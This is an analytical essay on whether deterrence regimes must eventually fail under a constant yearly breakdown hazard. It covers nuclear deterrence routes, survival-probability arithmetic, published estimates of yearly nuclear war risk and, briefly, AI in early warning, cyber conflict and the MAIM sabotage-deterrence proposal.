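# Does Deterrence Eventually Fail? Constant Breakdown Risk, Compounding and AI

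## Deterrence, breakdown and hazard

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by convincing them that the response will leave them worse off than if they had not acted. The idea has roots in the study of crime, where the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that offenders weigh the likely punishment against the likely gain. Since the late 1940s, strategists have applied it mainly to nuclear weapons, and governments now also use it against cyberattacks.

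A well-known argument holds that deterrence can't keep working for decades or centuries, even if it works on a given day. If there is some small chance of collapse every year, and that chance never shrinks, collapse becomes close to certain given enough years. Judging this argument requires some terms from strategy, to describe what collapses and how, and some from probability, to explain what a "chance every year" means.

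### Punishment and denial

A government can deter by punishment, threatening to inflict harm in return for an attack whether or not the attack achieves its aim. The standard example is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The United States threatened the Soviet Union with "unacceptable consequences" if it attacked America or its allies, a phrase that Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, interprets as nuclear devastation. To keep the threat believable even after a surprise attack, each superpower spread its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and long-range bombers, so that the other could not expect to destroy all of them before they could be used to retaliate. Strategists call this surviving ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. It could not stop incoming missiles, so any protection it gave came from discouraging the other side from launching them.

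Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country that stations enough troops on its border to repel an invasion gives its neighbour little reason to try one. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists several advantages of denial. A state can show its defences in exercises, but it is harder to prove that it would punish an attack. If deterrence fails, the troops on the border can still fight. A state that relied on threats of punishment is in a worse position, because it must either carry out the threat, perhaps with ruinous consequences, or let the attack pass.

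### From a single threat to a regime

Specialists distinguish immediate deterrence from general deterrence. Immediate deterrence is a one-off response to a particular threat, as when a government learns that a neighbour may invade next week and issues a warning. General deterrence is the standing effort to keep a rival from attacking over years in which mostly nothing happens.

A deterrence regime is a lasting arrangement in which each side refrains from an act because it expects the other's response to make the act not worth it. The term "regime" comes from international relations, where the usual definition is Krasner's, in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*: principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge". It is doubtful that mutual nuclear deterrence meets this definition. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security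 regimes*, concluded that no overall regime governed the superpowers' security relationship, although he found regimes that constrained them in parts of it. A question about long-run risk needs a looser definition, which requires converging expectations but not agreed rules. Two rivals with no signed agreement can be in a deterrence regime in this sense if each holds back year after year for fear of the other's response.

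A single threat, such as a warning about next week, holds or fails once, but a deterrence regime has to hold again in every period, so its risk of failure can accumulate over the years.

### Three routes to breakdown

Breakdown is the event that ends the restraint. Estimating its probability requires defining that event, and careful writers define it differently. Scouras counts any detonation of a nuclear weapon, deliberate or accidental, except for tests, because any use might draw in the major nuclear states. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, count only a nuclear attack by one state on another. If a terrorist detonated a stolen bomb, Scouras would count it as a breakdown, but Baum and his co-authors would do so only if it set off a war between states. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a given year can therefore report different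 probabilities.

Deterrence can break down through deliberate attack, when a leader decides that striking first is better than waiting. American planners in the Cold War worried most about a massive surprise strike on their nuclear forces, which they called a "bolt from the blue". Baum and colleagues describe the decision to attack in terms of two levels that change over time, a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons and its threshold for using them. The inclination rises with the threats the state faces or thinks it faces. The threshold depends on factors such as its leaders' attitudes and the strength of the international norm against nuclear use. The inclination is usually far below the threshold, and war begins when it rises above it.

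Escalation from a crisis is different because neither side need want nuclear war when the crisis begins. One government moves forces as a warning, the other responds, fighting starts, and at some point a nuclear strike looks to somebody like the least bad option left. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, distinguishes crises that lead directly to nuclear war from general conventional wars that become nuclear. This route may be changing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a policy paper on risks that cross several military domains (SIPRI, 2026), judges that escalation pathways are growing "more complex, unpredictable and numerous". Wan (2026), in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, links the unpredictability to cyber, space, AI and disinformation capabilities that increasingly overlap.

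Another kind of breakdown is an accident or a false alarm, meaning a signal of attack when there was none. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American missiles on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and he was right. If he and his superiors had believed the warning, the Soviet Union might have launched a "counterattack" against an attack that never happened. *Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) treats such a mistaken counterattack as the central danger in this category. Unauthorized use by a rogue officer or thieves fits most naturally in this category too, since no government chose it, though *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019) gives it a category of its own.

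These categories overlap. Wan points out that a leader who launches because of a false alarm has acted both deliberately and by mistake. In the best-known example, a political crisis and American ignorance both contributed to the danger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought a Soviet submarine into the area, and American ships dropped depth charges to force it to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Scouras, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for launch. The procedures required the consent of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him into surfacing.

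Baum and colleagues add that in other accounts, Arkhipov calmed an angry captain who never came close to launching anything. Scouras also holds that the close calls, accidents and false alarms of the Cold War were arguably more likely to end in nuclear use than any strategic calculation was. That seems plausible, but it relies on incidents like this one, and historians still dispute how close they came to disaster.

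### Hazard and survival probability

We can picture a regime as a game in which someone rolls a fair die every New Year's Day. The regime breaks down if the die lands on one and otherwise lasts another year.

The hazard is the chance of breakdown in a period, given that none has happened before it. In this game it is one in six every year. At the start, the chance that the game will end in exactly its tenth year is well below one in six, because it must first last nine years without a breakdown. But players who reach the tenth year face the same one-in-six chance of breakdown that they faced in the first.

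The survival probability is the chance that no breakdown has happened by a given date, or one minus the cumulative probability of failure. It is five in six after the first throw, and it can only fall or stay level as the date moves further off. The hazard can therefore stay constant for a century while the survival probability falls, and much confusion about nuclear risk comes from conflating the two. Someone who says that "the danger keeps growing" may mean that each year is more dangerous than the last, or only that there are more years to get through. Both quantities need a stated period, as Scouras insists for any talk of likelihood. "A one per cent chance of nuclear war" means very little without "this year" or "this century".

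The fair die has two properties that real regimes may lack. Its hazard is constant across periods, and its throws are independent, so the outcome in one period does not change the chance of breakdown in another.

People can easily assume a constant yearly risk without meaning to, because a long-run average looks like the chance for any given year. Even an accurate average can be a bad guide to a particular year. Baum and colleagues give an example from baseball. When they were writing, Cleveland's team had won the World Series twice in 114 years, a little under 2 per cent of the time, but oddsmakers gave it a one-in-six chance of winning in 2018 because that year's team was good.

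If the die had a small weight inside that slid a little towards one face each year, whatever numbers came up, the hazard would drift up or down rather than stay constant. The throws would still be independent, because no result would influence a later one. A slow change in technology that went on regardless of events would have the same effect on a deterrence regime.

Suppose instead that the players can open the die and move the weight in response to what they throw. Let a two stand for a crisis that stops short of war. After throwing a two, the players shift the weight so that a one is less likely next year. The throws are then no longer independent, and the chance of a one is no longer constant. Because a one ends the game, only events that the players survived can affect later throws, such as crises, false alarms, near misses and quiet years. The effect depends on how the players respond,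 and they may respond badly. After a bad scare, they could rearm, hold on to their grievance and make a one more likely than before.

In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), published in The Strategist, the political scientist Joseph Nye compares the risk of nuclear war to loaded dice, because what happens at one time can change the odds later. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely during the missile crisis of 1962. He allows that a purely accidental war might fit the model of a repeated coin flip. This suggests that false alarms from faulty equipment may behave more like a fair die, and crises between governments more like a loaded one. Barrett and colleagues model false alarms with Poisson processes, which in their simplest form are the continuous-time counterpart of a fair die, since events arrive at a steady average rate and no arrival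 affects the next.

### Final and recoverable breakdown

Some breakdowns of deterrence are final and others are recoverable. A final breakdown ends the regime for good, as rolling a one ends the game with the die. After a recoverable breakdown, the parties can restore deterrence.

An all-out nuclear war between large powers might leave no functioning governments to deter each other, so the first such war is nearly all that matters. Baum and colleagues accordingly treat the chance of at least one nuclear war as more important than the expected number. Smaller nuclear use is harder to place. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, as Wan describes it, presented nuclear weapons partly as a means of re-establishing deterrence after it had failed, which assumes that deterrence could still be restored. Perhaps it could, but conditions would be different after a first use. Scouras rejects expressing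 nuclear risk as a number of attacks per decade because the first use, and the world's reaction to it, would change the chance of a second.

A network intrusion is very different from this. If one state's hackers break into another's government computers, both states still exist the next morning and can still make the same threats. The victim removes the intruders, repairs the flaw and perhaps retaliates, and whatever deterrence regime existed continues. In the dice game, rolling a one would now lead to a fine instead of ending the game. The players would not be much troubled to learn that a one will almost certainly turn up eventually. They would want to know how often it turns up, how large the fine is and how long they need to recover.

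"Deterrence failed" can therefore describe either the end of a civilisation or a week of disruption for an IT department. Even among cyberattacks, one that shuts down hospitals or a power grid is a far more serious failure than a theft of emails, and a count that mixes them will show deterrence failing constantly. Defences that limit damage help keep a breakdown recoverable, which is another advantage of denial over punishment.

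### Three cases

Armed forces could use AI to detect missile launches sooner and to track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, states that doubt their own ability to strike back are likely to use AI in the riskiest ways. A breakdown of deterrence here would mean nuclear war, so the concern is a single event that could be final.

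In cyber conflict, attackers can use AI to find and exploit software flaws, and defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws first. A breakdown of deterrence here means a serious attack, usually one the victim can recover from. According to *Beyond deterrence*, states had already put more into offence at the expense of defence.

The third case is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Deterrence breaks down here if a state carries out the sabotage, and whether the two sides could recover depends on what was hit and how the victim responded.

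## The argument that deterrence must eventually fail

An early version of the argument came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former scientist who had spent twenty years as a government official. According to *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023), Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". Nye gives no source for the phrase, which probably goes back to Snow's address to scientists, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. The words "mathematical certainty" do not appear there. Snow claimed "the certainty of statistical truth" for a narrower prediction, that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness".

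Snow's deadline applied only if the world carried on as it was, with the superpowers failing to agree to stop nuclear tests, their arms race speeding up and other countries joining in. In that case, he predicted, China and several more states would have bombs within six years, and some of the world's bombs would go off within ten. Those explosions might or might not mean war.

No nuclear weapon went off by accident or in war during those ten years. Strictly, this doesn't refute Snow, because in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. But much of what he feared still happened. The arms race went on and China tested a bomb in 1964 without leading to the explosions he predicted, so "certainty" was much too strong a word.

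Snow's confidence may have come from thinking about fallout. In a speech at Dartmouth College, Snow (1960), in *Honorary Degree Assembly*, used the phrase "statistical morality" for acts that are harmless one at a time but harmful in large numbers. He said that a single test explosion does little damage, but enough of them will give a few children leukaemia, and nobody will ever know which children. This reasoning is sound for fallout, because fallout reaches so many people that even a tiny chance of illness for each one produces a fairly predictable number of deaths. The risk of nuclear war is not spread over many separate cases in this way. For war to become nearly certain, the large number must come from something else, such as the number of weapons, states or years.

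Others had a similar worry about accidents. *Accidental War*, which Goldstein and Miller wrote around 1962, described one camp that pointed to some 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. This camp doubted that anyone could keep an enormous arsenal intact for 20 years or more.

The phrase "mathematical certainty" came back in the 1980s with the Nuclear Freeze, a campaign for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. Nye quotes Helen Caldicott, one of its leaders, warning in 1984 that the build-up of weapons "will make nuclear war a mathematical certainty". In April of that year, a reader wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that war was already a mathematical certainty (*Nuclear weapons*, 1984). In *Helen Caldicott*, a 1982 profile in The Christian Science Monitor, Caldicott gave Americans two years to fill Congress with supporters of bilateral disarmament,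 after which "it will be too late".

Snow and Caldicott both thought the danger was growing, and a growing danger can justify a short deadline. The modern version of the argument requires weaker assumptions about any single year. Deterrence eventually fails even if the danger never grows, provided that it never shrinks.

Its most persistent advocate is Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography. In an early article, Hellman claimed to prove that a third world war was inevitable if humanity persisted in its "old mode of thinking". Gromyko and Hellman (1988) grouped chapters on the control of nuclear forces, computer failures and overlapping false alarms under the heading "Inevitability" in *Breakthrough*, a book published simultaneously in the United States and the Soviet Union. Like Snow's forecast, Hellman's conclusion is conditional on nobody changing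 course, and he offered it as a reason to change.

### Four premises and a formula

Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, puts the argument into one sentence: even a very low "(nondecreasing)" yearly likelihood of nuclear war would make catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. The word in parentheses is easy to skip, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something like it. In full, the simplest version has four premises:

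1. In every period there is some positive chance, p, that the regime breaks down.
2. The periods are independent, like throws of a fair die.
3. The chance is constant: p is the same in the hundredth period as in the first.
4. The horizon is long. The regime goes on facing this chance for a great many periods, and no peaceful exit, such as the end of the rivalry, comes first.

The conclusion is that breakdown becomes nearly certain.

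The proof takes a few lines. The chance of getting through the first year without a breakdown is 1 − p. A regime that does so faces the same odds in the second year, so its chance of surviving both years is (1 − p) × (1 − p). Each further year multiplies the result by 1 − p again, and after n years the survival probability is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The cumulative probability of failure is the remainder, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Because 1 − p is less than one, (1 − p)ⁿ gets arbitrarily close to zero as n grows but never reaches it. Under these premises, failure becomes more likely over time but is never certain by any given date.

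Hellman likewise treats each of sixty-six years of nuclear deterrence as a coin toss, with heads for war and tails for peace. The coin would have to be heavily biased towards tails.

Hellman acknowledges in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman 2020) that the risk has varied, peaking during the Cuban missile crisis and rising again during the wars in Georgia and Ukraine. He defends a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the next such crisis will come. That is reasonable for the next few decades, when a forecaster has little to go on except an average, but it gives no reason to think that the average will be the same in a thousand years. Hellman seems to agree. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf 2021), he allows that major events will change the risk over very long spans, and he extends his yearly estimate only to the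 next several decades. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022), he compares the risk to the world playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and once a year during it.

The conclusion can hold even if the hazard varies and a crisis in one year affects the next, as long as the hazard never falls below some positive level, whatever has happened before. Call this level the hazard floor, p. The chance of getting through any year is then at most 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n years is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which still shrinks towards zero as n grows. A nondecreasing hazard like the one Scouras describes has a floor because it never drops below its starting value.

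A critic must therefore show either that the hazard can keep falling towards zero fast enough, or that the regime is likely to end peacefully first. It isn't enough to show that the risk fluctuates or that leaders learn from crises. The physicist Richard Garwin once worked out a case in which the hazard fell steadily and the total risk stayed small for ever.

### How long is "eventually"?

The formula gives these probabilities that a regime will have broken down by a given date:

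| Horizon | Hazard of 1% a year | Hazard of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 99.996% | 63.2% |

People often estimate such figures by adding up the yearly chances, which works while the total is small. In a course handout, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) takes a risk of one in 10,000 a year and correctly gets about 1 per cent over a century. But he warns that the shortcut fails for larger risks, since a hundred years at 1 per cent would add up to 100 per cent, when the true figure is about 63 per cent. Scouras takes an estimate that terrorists have a 20 per cent chance each year of detonating a nuclear bomb in an American or European city. Adding up ten years of that gives an impossible 200 per cent. The formula gives 89 per cent, which Scouras rounds to 90, and he states that he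 is assuming a constant probability.

The half-life of a hazard is the time it takes for the survival probability to fall to one half. It is about 69 years at 1 per cent a year and about 693 years at 0.1 per cent. For small hazards, it is very nearly 0.69 divided by p. Hellman and Cerf write that a risk of 1 per cent a year gives a child born today worse-than-even odds of escaping nuclear war, which is right if the child would otherwise live past 69. Much smaller hazards also matter over a lifetime. In a published exchange with Dupuy, Hellman supposes a chance of one in 500 a year and finds that over a ninety-year life it comes to nearly one in six, the odds in a single round of Russian roulette.

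The mean waiting time, or average time until breakdown, is 1/p, which gives 100 years at 1 per cent and 1,000 years at 0.1 per cent. It is longer than the half-life because a few regimes last for a very long time and pull the average up. When the mean is 100 years, nearly two-thirds of regimes would break down within the first century, and those that survived it would still last another 100 years on average.

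The claim that failure is "nearly certain" means almost nothing without a date. If "nearly certain" means 99 per cent, a regime with a hazard of 1 per cent a year takes about 458 years to reach that probability of failure. At 0.1 per cent a year, it takes about 4,600 years. Over an American president's two terms, a regime with the lower hazard has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing, so a president might fairly call it very safe. A historian might also fairly call it doomed, but only by assuming that the hazard will stay constant for longer than any state has ever lasted.

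Even specialists can misjudge how fast these chances build up. In both The Strategist and *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye illustrates the argument by writing that a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years. Over 200 periods of 40 years, the right figure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, which leaves a 13 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war rather than 1 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take about 18,300 years, or a chance of about 2.3 per cent every 40 years. The mistake doesn't weaken Nye's own position, because he gives the example only to reject the comparison with coin flips.

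### More than one rivalry

So far p has stood for the hazard of a single regime. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs, though many of these, such as Britain and France, are not real rivals. If the rivalries don't affect one another, the chance that deterrence holds in all of them for a year is the product of their separate chances. With three rivalries this is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). When the hazards are small, the chance of at least one breakdown is very close to their sum.

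Ten rivalries with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year each therefore have a combined hazard of almost 1 per cent a year. The half-life of peace is about 693 years in each rivalry, but about 69 years across all ten. A government that looked only at its own rivalry could reasonably feel secure even though the risk of a breakdown in at least one of the ten was about ten times higher.

The same calculation applies to the number of weapons, which is one way to read Snow's phrase about enough bombs in the hands of enough states. Hellman and Cerf put the world's stockpile in September 2020 at 13,410. If each weapon had a one-in-a-million chance per year of exploding by accident, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one accidental explosion would be about 1.3 per cent a year. Snow could expect trouble within a decade because he was adding up risk across weapons and states as well as years.

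Adding the hazards can mislead, though. If one crisis tends to set off another, breakdowns come in clusters, and the chance of at least one is lower than the sum. A new rivalry may also change the hazards of the old ones. Scouras reports a consensus among security specialists that fewer nuclear states mean fewer pathways to nuclear war, but notes that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite, that more nuclear states make the world safer from nuclear war. For Waltz to be right, each new arsenal must make other states cautious enough that their hazards fall by more than the hazard it adds.

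That may happen in some regions, but the early years of a new arsenal look especially dangerous. Scouras points out that new nuclear states have little experience of managing nuclear crises, and that their rivals may be tempted to attack before the arsenal is ready. Nye adds that some regions have more coups and civil wars, and weaker civilian control of the armed forces, than others.

### Schlesinger and McNamara

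Two former American defense secretaries disagreed about how long deterrence could last. In a 2009 interview, which Hellman quotes, James Schlesinger said that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who was in office during the Cuban missile crisis, warned in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons" would eventually destroy nations.

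McNamara's claim depends on a hazard floor, meaning that no treaty, safety device or lesson from experience will ever push the chance of a fatal mistake towards zero. By saying "indefinite", he also assumes that deterrence will continue for a very long time and won't end peacefully. Finally, he must assume that the breakdown will be large enough to destroy nations, which a single accidental explosion would not be. The missile crisis is good evidence that the hazard was once well above zero, but much weaker evidence that it will always stay there. Since McNamara gave no date, no number of peaceful years could prove him wrong.

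Schlesinger said that the country would *need* deterrence, not that deterrence would always work. Hellman takes him to mean that the risk is acceptable. If so, Schlesinger must believe that the hazard is tiny or will keep falling. Suppose "more or less in perpetuity" means 500 years, and an acceptable risk means a 95 per cent chance that deterrence lasts that long. A constant hazard could then be no higher than about one in 10,000 a year. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting 500 years would be less than 1 per cent.

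One can also defend Schlesinger by accepting that deterrence will probably fail one day and arguing that giving it up would be worse. Nye argues along these lines that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build the weapons, and that a country that disarmed alone might embolden its enemies. Snow's answer was that arms control carried a "finite risk" while the arms race made disaster certain, and "between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate". But a finite risk also compounds if the world runs it every year. A disarmed world would carry its own risk if some government might secretly rebuild its arsenal, and if that yearly risk stayed above some fixed level greater than zero, disarmament would eventually fail too. The formula cannot show which of the two risks is smaller.

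## Estimating the yearly chance of nuclear war from a record without one

The argument's first premise is that the yearly hazard is above zero, but predicting when deterrence is likely to fail also requires an estimate of how large the hazard is. At 1 per cent a year, the half-life is 69 years; at 0.001 per cent, it is about 69,000 years.

There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so researchers can't estimate its yearly chance from how often it has happened, as insurers do with house fires. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide because Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Researchers have instead studied the crises and false alarms that might have led to nuclear war, or asked specialists for their opinion.

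### Ruling out the extremes

Hellman arrives at his estimate of about 1 per cent a year by ruling out rates ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10 per cent a year, he calculates, the chance of getting through sixty years of mutual deterrence would have been less than one in 500, so that rate is almost surely too high. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could go on for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1 per cent as the order of magnitude, meaning roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. Over ten years he informally asked about a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed with both limits.

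The upper limit is better supported than the lower one, because sixty years without a war is evidence against 10 per cent. The case against 0.1 per cent rests on a feeling that a thousand years is too long to expect deterrence to last, and the poll shows only that many people share that feeling. Hellman gives a better argument against 0.1 per cent in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. He dates the start of nuclear deterrence to 1955 and counts one major crisis, over Cuba, in the next 66 years. At that rate there would be about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

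Whether that is likely depends on how dangerous one such crisis is, and the people who managed the Cuban crisis disagreed about that. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. The chance that at least one of fifteen crises ends in war is 99.8 per cent at Kennedy's lower figure and 14 per cent at Bundy's. With one crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's range comes to about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year and Bundy's figure to 0.015 per cent, far below Hellman's lower limit. Defending a limit of 0.1 per cent on these grounds means assuming that a crisis like Cuba carries at least a 6.6 per cent chance of nuclear war. That judgement about 1962 is quite believable, but nobody can check it.

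In 2008 Hellman used a more elaborate method, which split the road to war into four steps: a triggering event, a major crisis, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. He estimated how often the first step occurs and multiplied by the chance that each step leads to the next. According to Barrett and colleagues, who borrowed some of his numbers, he counted three possible triggers and one major crisis in fifty years, which gives a 2 per cent yearly chance of a major crisis. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use between 1 and 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of first use between 0.02 and 1 per cent. The chance of full-scale war can be no higher, since it depends on first use escalating.

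Hellman's current estimate is therefore at or above the top of his old range. He says he used to choose conservative numbers to avoid seeming alarmist, and now simply tries to be accurate. He has also merged the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

### Counting false alarms

An estimate built from a chain of steps is more reliable when some of the steps happen often enough to count. False alarms do, and the United States once published figures for them. When one kind of sensor (satellite or radar) seemed to detect a missile, American officers held a Missile Display Conference. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second kind of sensor seemed to confirm the missile, they called a Threat Assessment Conference. In any year they held either two of these or none. A high-confidence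 warning would lead to a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles land. The United States is not known to have held one. Barrett and colleagues know of one rough equivalent, in 1995, when Russian leaders had to consider whether a Norwegian scientific rocket was an American missile.

Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events and conditions that must combine to produce an accident. For a mistaken war to start in calm times, a false alarm must occur, be promoted to the highest level, and lead to a decision to launch. The rate of such wars is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance of each later step. Adding these rates for the different kinds of alarm gives a total of x wars a year, so the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

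In a crisis less is required, and a minor alarm can be enough if officers fail to explain it in time. If they need y minutes on average and the leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that time runs out first is e^(−w/y), or 37 per cent when the two times are equal. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia is most likely 2 per cent and no more than 6 per cent, with each crisis lasting between 13 and 30 days.

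Because they were unsure of almost every input, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The yearly chance of a mistaken war had a mean of 2 per cent and a median of 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed instead that no leader would believe a warning of attack in calm times, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

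The estimate is weakest on the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false warning, because no leader has ever done so. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from zero to one as equally credible, then update on those n cases. This gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2), or one in three after a single top-level alarm that ended without a launch. A reader who thinks hardly any president would start a nuclear war because of a radar operator's report would give low probabilities more weight from the start and get a much smaller number.

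Halving the rate of false alarms doesn't halve the estimated risk, because the same rule gives each alarm a higher chance of promotion to the highest level when there are fewer harmless alarms on record. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that they left out many ways for things to go wrong. Their data were about thirty years old when they wrote, and don't cover later changes in warning systems, including the use of AI.

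### Adding up three routes

Lundgren estimates the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War from crises, mishaps, and conventional wars that turn nuclear. For the Cuban crisis, he takes the midpoint between Kennedy's and Bundy's opinions, 21.3 per cent, and lowers it because the crisis ended without war. He assumes that the other crises were together as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. Because they also ended without nuclear war, he lowers his estimate again, to 7.5 per cent for one such crisis and 14.3 per cent for two.

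Lundgren starts his count of mishaps with a list of twenty compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, and doubles it to allow for Soviet mishaps that never became public. He adds some later discoveries and weights each mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. He then counts one of them, the 1983 alarm that Petrov reported as false, as a case in which someone did make that mistake.

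This classification is strange, because the officer on duty judged the alarm correctly. Lundgren argues that Petrov had no hard evidence and broke with standard procedure, so the Soviet system had in effect made the mistake and one man had hidden it. Lundgren estimates the risk from mishaps during the Cold War at 34.9 per cent with the incident included and 14.6 per cent without it.

For the third route, Lundgren assumes that without nuclear weapons, a war among most of the great powers would begin in about 2.5 per cent of peaceful years. He treats the long peace since 1945 as evidence that nuclear weapons prevent some of these wars, and assumes that 65 per cent of those that still break out would turn nuclear. This route adds a 19.2 per cent chance of nuclear war.

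Lundgren estimates that the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War was 44.3 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year, counting only the crises and mishaps that took place. His estimate rises to 60.9 per cent, or 2.1 per cent a year, when he includes conventional war and the crises and mishaps that could easily have taken place. When he halved or doubled ten of his assumptions, the second estimate ranged from 16.4 to 94.7 per cent, or about 0.4 to 6.5 per cent a year.

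### Asking specialists and forecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of nuclear specialists. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 specialists and 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent. The specialists and forecasters spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires.

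It's hard to say whether superforecasters or specialists deserve more trust. Superforecasters have beaten specialists and intelligence analysts before, but mostly on questions that resolved within six months. Specialists have a short and unflattering record on this subject. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, the median specialist estimated a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only mild evidence that they overestimated the risk, because an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

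After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, professional forecasters recruited by an online prediction platform put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). They thought the yearly risk during the Cold War was about the same. Lundgren's estimates for that period are roughly four to six times higher.

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) combines several kinds of evidence to estimate a yearly chance of 1.1 per cent for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. The first figure matches the plain average of four numbers. Two of these are the historical rate of 1.4 per cent, which counts the bombing of Japan as one nuclear war in 74 years, and 2.2 per cent from the Lugar survey. The other two are about 0.4 per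 cent each, from a 2008 survey about wars killing at least a million people and from superforecasters whose question required only one death. The second figure matches the average of the 0.9 per cent median from Barrett and colleagues, 0.24 per cent from a survey of security experts and 0.01 per cent from superforecasters.

The largest number has the most influence on a simple average, and here it comes from Lugar's survey, which has also held up worst over time. Rethink Priorities itself calls the results "deceptively precise".

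| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% median, 2% mean |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 1.3% or 2.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
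| Williams and colleagues, specialists | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.05% |

Most of these figures lie within a factor of ten of one another, but this is weaker agreement than it may seem because the sources borrow from each other. Barrett and colleagues use Hellman's crisis rate and the Lugar survey, Rethink Priorities uses Barrett's result and the Lugar survey, and Hellman and Lundgren both rely on Kennedy and Bundy.

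Medians also hide how far individuals disagree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on workshops in which 36 specialists and forecasters considered hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that the fighting would escalate from each threshold to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. The smallest estimates probably mean little more than "never". These are chances within a crisis rather than yearly rates, but anyone who estimates a yearly rate from how often crises occur also needs a figure of this kind.

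### Whether to use numbers at all

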